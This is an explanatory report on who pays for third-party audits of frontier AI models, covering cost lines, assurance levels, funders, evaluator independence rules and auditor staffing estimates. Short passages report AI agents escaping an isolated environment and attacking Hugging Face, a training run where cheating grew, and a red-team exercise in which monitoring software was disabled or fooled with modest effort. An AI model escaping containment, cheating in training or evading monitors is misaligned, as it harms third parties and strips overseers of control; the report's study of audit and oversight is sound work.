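# Who pays for third-party audits of frontier AI models

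## What a frontier AI audit is and what has to be paid for

A frontier AI audit is an outside check of a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The auditor examines the company's models, safeguards or working practices and compares them with a standard or with the company's own claims, much as an accountant examines a company's books for investors. The auditor uses information that the company keeps from the public, which includes much of what an outsider would want to know about a frontier model. Some of it is confidential for good reason, since a full account of how a safeguard works also helps anyone trying to break it.

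Third-party audits of frontier AI models need scarce specialists, a lot of computing power ("compute") and oversight of the auditors. Before such audits existed, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers could pay for them. It did not choose among these options and recommended a task force to study them.

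### The terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which has the same lead author, is the most detailed proposal for audits of this kind. It defines a model as "frontier" if its performance on a broad set of general capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a model or substantially extends the abilities of an existing one, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. Because the threshold rises as the best models improve, a developer that stops improving its models drops out after about a year, and new developers can enter at any time. Anyone budgeting for audits therefore cannot treat the number of companies as fixed.

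An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do: whether it can write working code for a cyberattack, say, or whether it deceives its users. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for assessments of organisations as well. The narrow sense suits budgeting better, because testing a model consumes compute while inspecting a company mostly consumes people's time.)

An audit usually includes evaluations but covers more. A developer's flagship product could pass every test while an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards goes unexamined, so correct test results could still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers decide on releases. That breadth is a large part of why an audit costs more than a round of tests.

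### One audit, from scoping to report

An audit starts with a contract in which the auditor and developer agree which risks and systems the audit covers and what the auditor may see and publish. At present, they mostly negotiate these terms confidentially and from scratch for each audit, which requires specialists and lawyers on both sides before testing begins.

The auditor also needs access to the model, at minimum through its programming interface (API) with generous limits on the number of queries. Deeper work may require a version with the safeguards removed, the model's internal numbers, or unpublished risk assessments and records of decisions. A leak would do more damage at each step, so the developer may insist on monitored laptops, work at its own premises or a sealed computing environment. The environment must also hide the auditor's test questions from the developer, which could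 otherwise train its next model on them. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this two-way protection with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems not in production use.

The auditors then gather evidence. They run their own private tests, try to break the safeguards as an attacker would, read documents and interview staff. They may also repeat the developer's tests to check the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, comprehensive replication takes substantial time and compute, and assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Frontier models also give varying answers to the same prompt, so a single run of a test is weak evidence, and each repetition adds to the compute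 bill.

Before the report is final, the developer can correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the report states its scope, how much confidence it deserves, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company's board receives the full text, and outsiders receive a summary. The conclusions hold only while the model and its safeguards stay materially the same, so some monitoring has to continue.

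Real engagements are much shorter than this description suggests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates. METR, an organisation that tests how far AI models can act on their own, received its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR went from first version to preliminary findings in ten days. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These were evaluations rather than full audits, but any auditor who works around release dates will face the same rush. An organisation that must start within days of a developer's request has to keep paying its staff between engagements.

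### Five cost lines

The costs of auditing fall into five categories. Each includes fixed costs, which remain even if there are few audits, and costs that rise with every audit.

| Cost line | Largely fixed | Rises with the number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor staff | Developing tests; training; keeping specialists between engagements | Days spent on testing, interviews and reports |
| Compute | Shared testing infrastructure | Running the audited model, including repeat runs |
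| Secure access to models and documents | Sealed environments, secure devices, standard legal terms | Set-up for each new model; on-site visits |
| Supervision of auditors | Writing standards, running accreditation, a core of inspectors | Inspecting audits, repeating some of them, investigating failures |
| The developer's own staff time | Record-keeping; a permanent contact team | Answering questions, sitting for interviews, checking drafts |

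If the fixed costs are F a year and each audit adds v, then n audits a year cost F + nv, or F/n + v each on average. Fixed costs make up most of that average at three audits a year, but far less of it at fifty. A fee that covers only v will keep a busy auditor working but won't pay for building the tests or the secure rooms.

Two of the five lines are easy to leave out of a budget. The developer's staff have to find documents and explain systems, but their time never appears on the auditor's invoice. Compute is also easy to overlook when the developer donates it. METR takes no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models). So one party can pay for the auditor's staff while another pays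 for the compute in the same audit. A budget that lists donated tokens at zero will fall short when the donation stops.

The supervision line pays for a supervisor that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. They suggest that one way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access. A supervisor that used this method would need its own staff, compute and secure access, so its budget would include smaller versions of the other costs.

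### Why deeper audits cost more

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this difference and give rough prices for them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its API, plus some internal information about it | $300,000–$600,000 |
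| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; safety documents; staff across several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view inside all models; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

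An AAL-1 auditor looks for glaring problems and otherwise largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's own tests, compares written policy with what staff actually do, and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. This can expose sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes the company is not deliberately deceiving anyone. The auditor mostly drops that assumption at AAL-3 and drops it entirely at AAL-4.

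The upper levels cost more mainly because the auditor has to show that nothing is missing. An auditor can confirm a claim about one model by examining it, but to rule out a second, hidden model, the auditor has to account for what the developer's computing hardware has been doing and keep tracking it. AAL-4 adds several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, so that one compromised team cannot spoil the result. This means paying for much of the same work more than once.

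Brundage and colleagues give these prices "with very high uncertainty", and nobody has yet carried out an audit at the upper levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be possible in 2027 at the earliest. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 if money was spent on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Automation may lower costs, but they add that higher stakes may justify spending more on compute, which could cancel the saving.

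The total cost of auditing a developer also depends on the number of audits. METR lists five reports from 2025 that cover OpenAI models, all done in partnership with the company. At the AAL-1 price, five engagements would cost one developer $1.5 million to $3 million a year. METR's actual work was probably cheaper, since it concentrated on autonomous capabilities and took two or three weeks in the cases with known dates. The number of audits still matters because Brundage and colleagues want major releases and serious incidents to trigger reviews in addition to the annual or half-yearly examination of how the company is run. They would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and soon move the few most advanced ones up to AAL-2, which calls for deeper audits.

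### Who pays, who selects and who sets the standard

The payer finances the audit, the selector chooses the auditor, and the standard-setter sets the standard against which the auditor judges the developer. One company can hold all three roles, or three separate bodies can hold one each. The source of the money therefore doesn't determine who holds the other two roles, though people often argue about "company-funded audits" as if it did.

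The party that selects an auditor need not be the one that pays it. The developer pays METR no fee but still decides whether METR sees the model before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation for future access may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, so removing the fee leaves the developer with much of the power it has from selecting its evaluator. A developer could also pay a compulsory charge into a common fund and have no say in who audits it. Critics usually have in mind direct payment, in which the developer both selects the auditor and pays the bill.

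A weak standard can make an audit less useful even when the other two questions have good answers. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have some safety policy but specify little of its content, so an independent and well-paid auditor may end up certifying that a company kept its own lenient promises. Raising the assurance level does not help, because the level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how demanding the standard was.

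At the top of the scale, Brundage and colleagues make it a condition of AAL-3 that someone other than the audited company pay. They also want research on alternatives to direct payment to show progress by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a particular payment model. The Frontier Model Forum also lists sustainable funding among the field's unresolved issues. Since 2020, the literature has made less progress on who should pay auditors than on what auditors should do.

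### Start-up, growth and mature phases

An audit regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine who is audited, who does the auditing, what standard applies and who pays. Its finances depend heavily on its age.

In the start-up phase, audits are few and voluntary, and their methods are unsettled. Most of the cost is fixed, and charging it to the few developers who volunteer would penalise them for cooperating. Frontier AI was in this phase at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that standards were still at an early stage.

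The growth phase begins when audit coverage rises and some audits become compulsory. Qualified people are now the main shortage. The Frontier Model Forum already finds few experts who combine skill in testing AI with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and training more takes time. If demand for audits exceeds supply, auditors face pressure to do shallow work. The supervisor also has to hire inspectors before there are many audits to inspect, so it has to spend money before fees come in.

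In the mature phase, audits are routine and compulsory and follow settled standards. Fixed costs are spread over many audits, and auditors can use past audits to estimate what the next one will require, so a regulator can set a fee in advance with some confidence. Frontier AI may only partly reach this phase. Accounting rules change slowly, but a test that separated safe models from dangerous ones last year may be useless for this year's models. Auditors will therefore probably have to keep paying for new methods long after the rest of the regime is stable.

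## Who pays for outside evaluations today

Developers pay for most of the published testing of frontier models because they do most of it themselves. The best count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and testing. For each evaluation cited in the cards, the study identified who ran it and who funds that evaluator. It classed 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped as internal, which leaves about 166 run by others, or roughly two per system card.

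### Counting evaluations and tracing their funders

The study includes few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Their money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce in a field this small. Some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

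Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as the main private specialists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nearly the same organisations, with Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) testing for cyberattacks and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. An evaluator that specialises in one kind of risk can work with only a handful of developers, so falling out with one is expensive.

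The 68% is a share of evaluations, so we can infer little from it about shares of spending. A quick run of multiple-choice questions can count as much as a three-week investigation. Developers also write the system cards, so they decide which outside work appears there. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote the results that suit them through the access they grant and the findings they feature. Much outside work never appears in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of testing for problems such as bias and environmental cost, drew on 248 third-party sources and 186 reports from developers.

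The funding data has bigger gaps, since the researchers could only map what evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks and tracks trends, lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. METR receives some of its money through pooled funds rather than directly from the original donors. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, and one clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor who signs it may not be free to reveal the fee.

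Foundations usually like to announce their grants, while commercial contracts often include confidentiality clauses, so the publicly known funding probably makes the field look more reliant on charity than it is. Better reporting by evaluators would make the funding clearer. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works, proposes that every evaluation report identify the auditor and describe the resources the auditor had access to, among other things. Reports could easily state who paid as well.

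### Charitable money

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that depends on donations. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR may collect and spend the commitments over several years. The increase is still large relative to METR's earlier plans. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had asked for about $5 million for each of its main workstreams in 2026.

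METR's first institutional-scale funding came through The Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for a joint programme called Project Canary (RAND, 2024). The two organisations were to develop evaluation tools that all frontier developers could use and to test each new generation of models before release, and they promised to share their methods with other researchers. A grant suits this work because a developer paying for its own audit has little reason to fund tools that its competitors will also use.

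METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work that donors had helped fund up to June 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. It seems unlikely that any single developer would have paid for a study of itself and three rivals.

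METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited hiring to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay. After the donations arrived, she told Business Insider that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Some non-profits depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for nearly all the large donations the organization has received since 2022, and these total about $50 million. Roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grant-maker. Its October 2026 grant alone was $22.7 million, more than METR received in all of 2024.

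A smaller organisation gives a useful figure for the cost of staff. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work on auditing policy and standards. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The full budget works out at about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's $71 million would keep fifty people at work for about three years. (METR has slightly fewer full-time staff than that. AVERI is mainly a think tank, though, so a testing organisation's costs could be a good deal higher.)

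The donor lists of these organisations overlap, which is consistent with the ICML study. Coefficient Giving funds both Epoch AI and AVERI. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund appear on the donor lists of both Epoch AI and METR, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has supported METR and AVERI. The overlap may be innocent, since few organisations can do the work and informed donors tend to find the same ones. But if one foundation changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose funding in the same year.

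Redwood Research, which tests safety methods for AI and worked with METR on a recent investigation, has had especially uneven income. It reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Non-profits sometimes record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Redwood lost its donors. Redwood still had $2.9 million of expenses in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. It could keep paying its researchers because it had reserves, which a younger evaluator might not have.

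Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a system that can grow, and proposes a fund financed by the developers instead. The recent grants to METR and Epoch AI slightly weaken the objection about size, at least for the best-known organisations, but they don't make philanthropic support more predictable.

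### Public money

Governments fund evaluations by running their own testing bodies and by paying private ones. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. Legislatures fund both from general taxation, so a new government can cut their budgets but a developer can't do so in retaliation.

Public funding does not guarantee access to models. OpenAI describes its work with both institutes as collaboration, and according to the Future of Life Institute's record of outside testing, the UK institute worked on an early model snapshot that the developer had supplied. Where the law does not require developers to hand over a model before release, a government tester must ask for it, much as METR does.

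Some public money goes to private evaluators. The UK institute helps fund METR, an American non-profit. METR also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract, and its *Featured Research* lists the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, as a body METR assists. Epoch AI has done technical consultations for the same office and for the UK's technology ministry.

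Charities also fund evaluation work done for government. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that would test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office. The task force was to finish before the Office's new enforcement powers took effect in August. Another grant pays FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to develop manipulation evaluations for a consortium that works for the Office.

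Two hundred thousand dollars is a small sum for the European Union, so it is odd that a charity had to provide it. Donors who pay for a regulator's measurements also influence which risks it can measure first. Outside funding also makes budgeting harder, because a regulator's published accounts will understate the cost of its evaluations if outsiders have paid for some of them.

### Investors, customers and developers

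Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its chief executive told CNBC that the company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. The round is more than half of what METR raised in six months, but Vals AI's investors will expect a return.

That expectation affects which tests get built. A law firm choosing between models might well pay to learn which one reads contracts best. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model would help build a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Investor money can therefore expand commercial testing quickly while leaving tests for the most serious risks to other funders.

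Apollo Research sees a similar problem when the developer is the customer. It wants outsiders to examine models during training, when signs of deception may appear and then vanish before release. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises Apollo's case, including its doubts about selling these assessments to developers as help with debugging. Developers already look for the faults that hurt their products, and their own engineers are better placed to find them. Outsiders are most needed where developers have the least reason to investigate. If Apollo is right, developers who buy assessments voluntarily will pay for the wrong tests, even with generous budgets.

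Other buyers may appear. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large corporate customers could start to demand audits. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has already given money to AVERI, a think tank, though as a donation and not to buy audits. Brundage said the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing.

Developers pay some outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline. It may pay them directly, subsidise their use of its models, or both, and it never makes payment depend on the results. Epoch AI's published list of engagements includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a mathematics benchmark developed with OpenAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Anthropic also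 pays Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its own tests rather than run full tests themselves. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Their recommendations led to changes in the final procedure. Outsiders need far less compute for a review like this, but it leaves the developer in charge of the experiment.

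### How evaluators limit developers' influence

Four non-profits have published rules on money from developers, and they have drawn the line in different places.

| Organisation | Cash from developers | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses payment for risk assessments | Refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees; accepts free access and tokens |
| AVERI | Refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives | Accepts gifts from non-executive employees; accepts API credits from six companies |
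| FAR.AI | Charges market rates where practical | Limits for-profit developers' money to 10% of annual revenue |
| Epoch AI | Aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge | Seeks full editorial independence over published work; invests partly in AI and semiconductor shares |

METR's refusal means that it cannot lose a fee over an unwelcome finding. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, which should cover employees who give through an intermediary. This is stricter than METR's earlier policy, which Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, had described as open to gifts from individual employees so long as they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. Half is a lot for an evaluator to receive from people whose savings may be mostly in their employer's shares. The current wording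 does not obviously cover former employees, who may also still own shares.

METR's policy on payment still leaves developers in control of access, as the investigation into the Hugging Face attack shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR took no payment. The investigators worked for six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed much of what the agents had written to each other, but OpenAI's control over access limited what they could examine. According to MINT Lab, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. That question mattered because OpenAI's own report described a training run in which cheating had increased and training had then reinforced it.

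Critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its personal connections. Its staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of its funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports on these doubts and names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, but notes that this does not mean the Amodeis fund METR.

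None of this is evidence that anyone has changed a finding to favor a developer. Most people with the right expertise have worked at the same few companies, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would struggle to do the work. But a ban on developers' money would not guarantee independence, since a researcher may go easy on former colleagues without receiving anything from them.

AVERI's rule on gifts from AI company staff is looser than METR's. It bars donations from executives, who have the most obvious interest in a favourable audit, but accepts money from other current and former employees. Brundage sees these donors as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability. He may be right about many of them, but job title is a poor guide to financial interest, since an early engineer can own more of a company than a recently hired executive.

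AVERI has also carried out one unpaid evaluation, a 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed environment built with OpenMined's software. The purpose was to try out the method. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. An evaluator can therefore turn down a developer's money without the public learning anything new about the model's safety.

The larger gap in both METR's and AVERI's rules is free API credits, which a developer can withdraw. AVERI takes credits from several competing companies, which protects it somewhat if one withdraws them. But this doesn't help much with an audit of a particular model, because credits for Claude can't be used to test GPT.

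FAR.AI, by contrast, worries that if a charity tests a rich company's model for free, its donors end up subsidising a company that could easily pay. It therefore charges market rates, and it limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its total so that it does not need any developer's business to survive. The limit also keeps the work small, since a single $500,000 audit each year would require at least $4.5 million in other income. A research organisation that takes occasional contracts can operate under this rule, but a firm that only audits developers could not.

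FAR.AI keeps the right to publish non-confidential insights and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. But its confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

Epoch AI also says it charges to avoid subsidising its partners by accident. It owns AI and semiconductor stocks, and explains that gains on them would give it more money in a future where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but an auditor with the same holdings would have a financial interest in the success of the industry it was judging. Financial auditors generally may not own shares in the companies they audit, and the people designing an audit regime for frontier AI would need to decide whether to copy that rule.

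An evaluator's publication rights can matter more than its fee. OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews what they publish to protect secrets and check facts. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require its written approval before an assessor publishes, though one excerpt exempts results obtained from models the public can already use and lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years. OpenAI's description does not suggest that assessors who decline payment are exempt from this review. The Future of Life Institute reports similar terms at other companies, where evaluators can publish only after the company has read the text and possibly removed parts of it.

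Evaluators also need developers' staff to speak openly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If employees stop talking, outside evaluators will learn less from interviewing them, even evaluators who have never taken a developer's money.

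## Dividing the work between public and private auditors and counting the staff

A government has to decide how to divide the work between public and private auditors before it can estimate how many people to employ. A public body that tests models itself needs specialists in every risk it covers, while one that only checks private auditors' work can manage with fewer people.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine other industries to find a sensible way to divide audits between public and private auditors. They recorded who audits what in each industry, identified what those with heavy government involvement had in common, and applied the findings to AI.

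### Nine comparison industries

The nine cases are the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio-frequency devices, the annual accounts of listed companies, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in three settings: nuclear power plants, the power grid and defence contractors. The researchers used American rules for every case except online platforms, for which they used the EU's.

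Every audit can be divided into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

To explain such differences, Stein and colleagues rated each industry high, medium or low on seven "demand-side" factors, which describe the risk and the difficulty of auditing it. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so they used proxy measures.

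| Demand-side factor | Stand-in | Rating for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international technical standards and the share still in draft | High, possibly medium |
| Harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood in the UK's National Risk Register | Anywhere from low to high |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | Medium |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, which rises as a few firms dominate | High, possibly medium |
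| Cost of verifying claims | How invasive the tests are | Medium, possibly high |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government rules on who may see it | Low, possibly high |
| Rarity of the skills | Average private-sector salary | High, possibly medium |

The "supply-side" factors are the auditor's independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A public body is usually independent of the company and can insist on access, but it can't expand quickly. Private auditors appointed by the government bring specialist skills, but appointing them causes delay and they may lack security clearance. Auditors chosen by the company can expand fastest when demand rises, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want repeat business. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

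Governments did more of the auditing in concentrated industries with high "criticality", a combination of severe and uncertain risks, costly verification and sensitive information. Nuclear cybersecurity had the most government involvement and the highest average rating across the demand-side factors, 2.66 on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Aviation was second in both, with an average of 2.43. Radio devices and accounting shared the lowest average, 1.43, and private auditors did most of the auditing in both.

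Advanced AI scored somewhere between 1.7 and 2.86, with the low end below the power grid's score and the high end above that of nuclear plants. A government can't use the ratings alone to decide which industry to copy, because someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a remote possibility and someone who expects one could both apply the method correctly and get opposite answers.

### Criticality, efficiency and the suitable auditor

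Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into a procedure with three steps, which a government would apply to each kind of audit separately.

1. **Criticality.** The government judges how severe and uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check the developer's claims, and how much damage a leak of the evidence could do. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor whom the government appoints. The developer may select the auditor only if the risk is well understood and the tests follow a standard procedure.
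2. **Efficiency.** The government asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickest. Private auditors have the advantage when there are many audits and the evidence isn't sensitive.
3. **Suitable auditor.** The government picks the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

For frontier AI, the procedure directly involves public bodies in model tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and need sensitive information or deep access. Deep access means access to the model's internal workings ("white-box") or something between that and ordinary use ("grey-box"). The researchers suggest that a joint team of officials, government-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer could run these tests. Private auditors would examine how the company manages risk, check most of its security and run routine benchmarks.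 A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work.

Handing security audits to private firms is the least convincing part of this division of work, because a list of weaknesses in a developer's defences would help someone trying to steal the model. Stein and colleagues make an exception for "certain kinds" of security audit, and elsewhere they call security audits sensitive for national security. A government that took this concern seriously might also keep much of the security work for public auditors.

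The division can also change over time. In aviation, medical products and several of the cybersecurity cases, public bodies learned from their continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and later left more of the auditing to private firms. Frontier AI could follow the same path as its audit regime matures. Spending on a public testing team would then be partly an investment in the standards that private auditors use later.

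One organisation can run a test that another has built. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the University of Oxford, describes four ways to build evaluations: the government can build them itself, work with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the job to AI companies. A small public team could therefore run sensitive tests commissioned from outsiders. Having AI companies build the tests would save the most public staff time, but a company would know the questions in its own tests in advance.

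### Weak points in the comparison

Nine cases can show a correlation but not its cause. The researchers also didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes produces good audits. They assumed, following a theory of how organisations combine public and private control, that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions of the industry. A regime could fit the pattern perfectly and still miss serious faults. They also acknowledge that politics and historical accident shape regimes, so the pattern may partly reflect which industries had scandals and when.

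The ratings are also fragile. The researchers based the harm rating for medical software on an accident with dangerous goods, and the one for online platforms on public disorder. Their table gives both events a limited impact and a 1–5% likelihood, so by their own thresholds both harm ratings should be low. Yet they rated medical software high and online platforms low. Correcting this entry would cut medical software's average from 2.29 to 2.0, the same as online platforms.

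Because of these problems, the procedure is more useful as a list of questions than as a finding about what works. The central recommendation doesn't depend on the scores, since as few people as possible should see evidence about how to misuse a model, and governments already know how to vet people and handle secrets.

### Scaling up from other regulators

Stein and colleagues estimate the size of the public workforce by counting the audit staff at existing regulators and scaling the result to the AI industry. For aviation, for example, they took two divisions of the Federal Aviation Administration, with 5,140 and 1,354 staff, and divided each division's staff equally among its listed tasks. The tasks that resembled auditing came to 1,822 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time for a year). The US commercial aircraft industry had revenue of about $63 billion,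 which gives 28.9 auditors per $1 billion of revenue. They put the US generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so the same ratio would give it about 720 auditors, which they report as a range of 600–900.

The last column of the table below extends the calculation to an industry of $150 billion, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Regulated activity | Audit staff (FTE) | FTE per $1 billion | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $150 billion |
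|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | 10,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 | 4,300 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 | 2,000 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 | 980 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 8 | 0.24 | Under 30 | 36 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 | 29 |
| Accounting | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains as critical and concentrated as the industries near the top of the table.

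Some of the rows are weak evidence. The nuclear ratio is so high because the researchers divided 36 staff by the plants' cybersecurity spending, about $0.36 billion, rather than by the nuclear industry's revenue. That division should also give 100 staff per $1 billion, not 66.67, and the corrected ratio would put the scaled figure at 2,500, outside the published range. The accounting ratio is too low because it counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handle appointments and budgets for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but leaves out the board's own inspectors. Using it to estimate the staff needed to supervise private auditors would give a number close to zero.

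The industry is now far larger than $25 billion, and the method overestimates the staff needed as revenue grows. At $150 billion, the aviation ratio gives 4,300 auditors, more than twice the number the researchers counted for all of US aviation. Split among six developers, that is more than 700 each. A developer's revenue rises when more people use the same model, but this doesn't create another model to audit. More users may justify a more careful audit, since a failure would hurt more people, but surely not six times the staff. Stein and colleagues concede in a footnote that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits. A headcount for today's industry has to be based on the audits themselves.

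### Counting the audits

A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of audits by the work each one takes:

FTE = (D × R × K × a × w + D × b × u) ÷ W × (1 + m)

*D* is the number of developers, *R* is the number of releases each makes in a year, and *K* is the number of risk areas tested at each release. Each model audit takes *a* auditors *w* weeks. Each developer also has one organisational audit a year, which takes *b* people *u* weeks. *W* is the number of working weeks in a year, and *m* is the extra share of staff needed for developing methods and management.

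Every input in the following example is an assumption:

- Six developers with four releases a year and four risk areas need 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 model audits.
- Twelve auditors for three weeks each makes 96 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 person-weeks.
- One organisational audit per developer, with ten people for eight weeks, adds 6 × 10 × 8 = 480 person-weeks.
- The total of 3,936 person-weeks, divided by 44 working weeks, is about 90 FTE.
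- Adding 30% for methods and management gives about 116 FTE.

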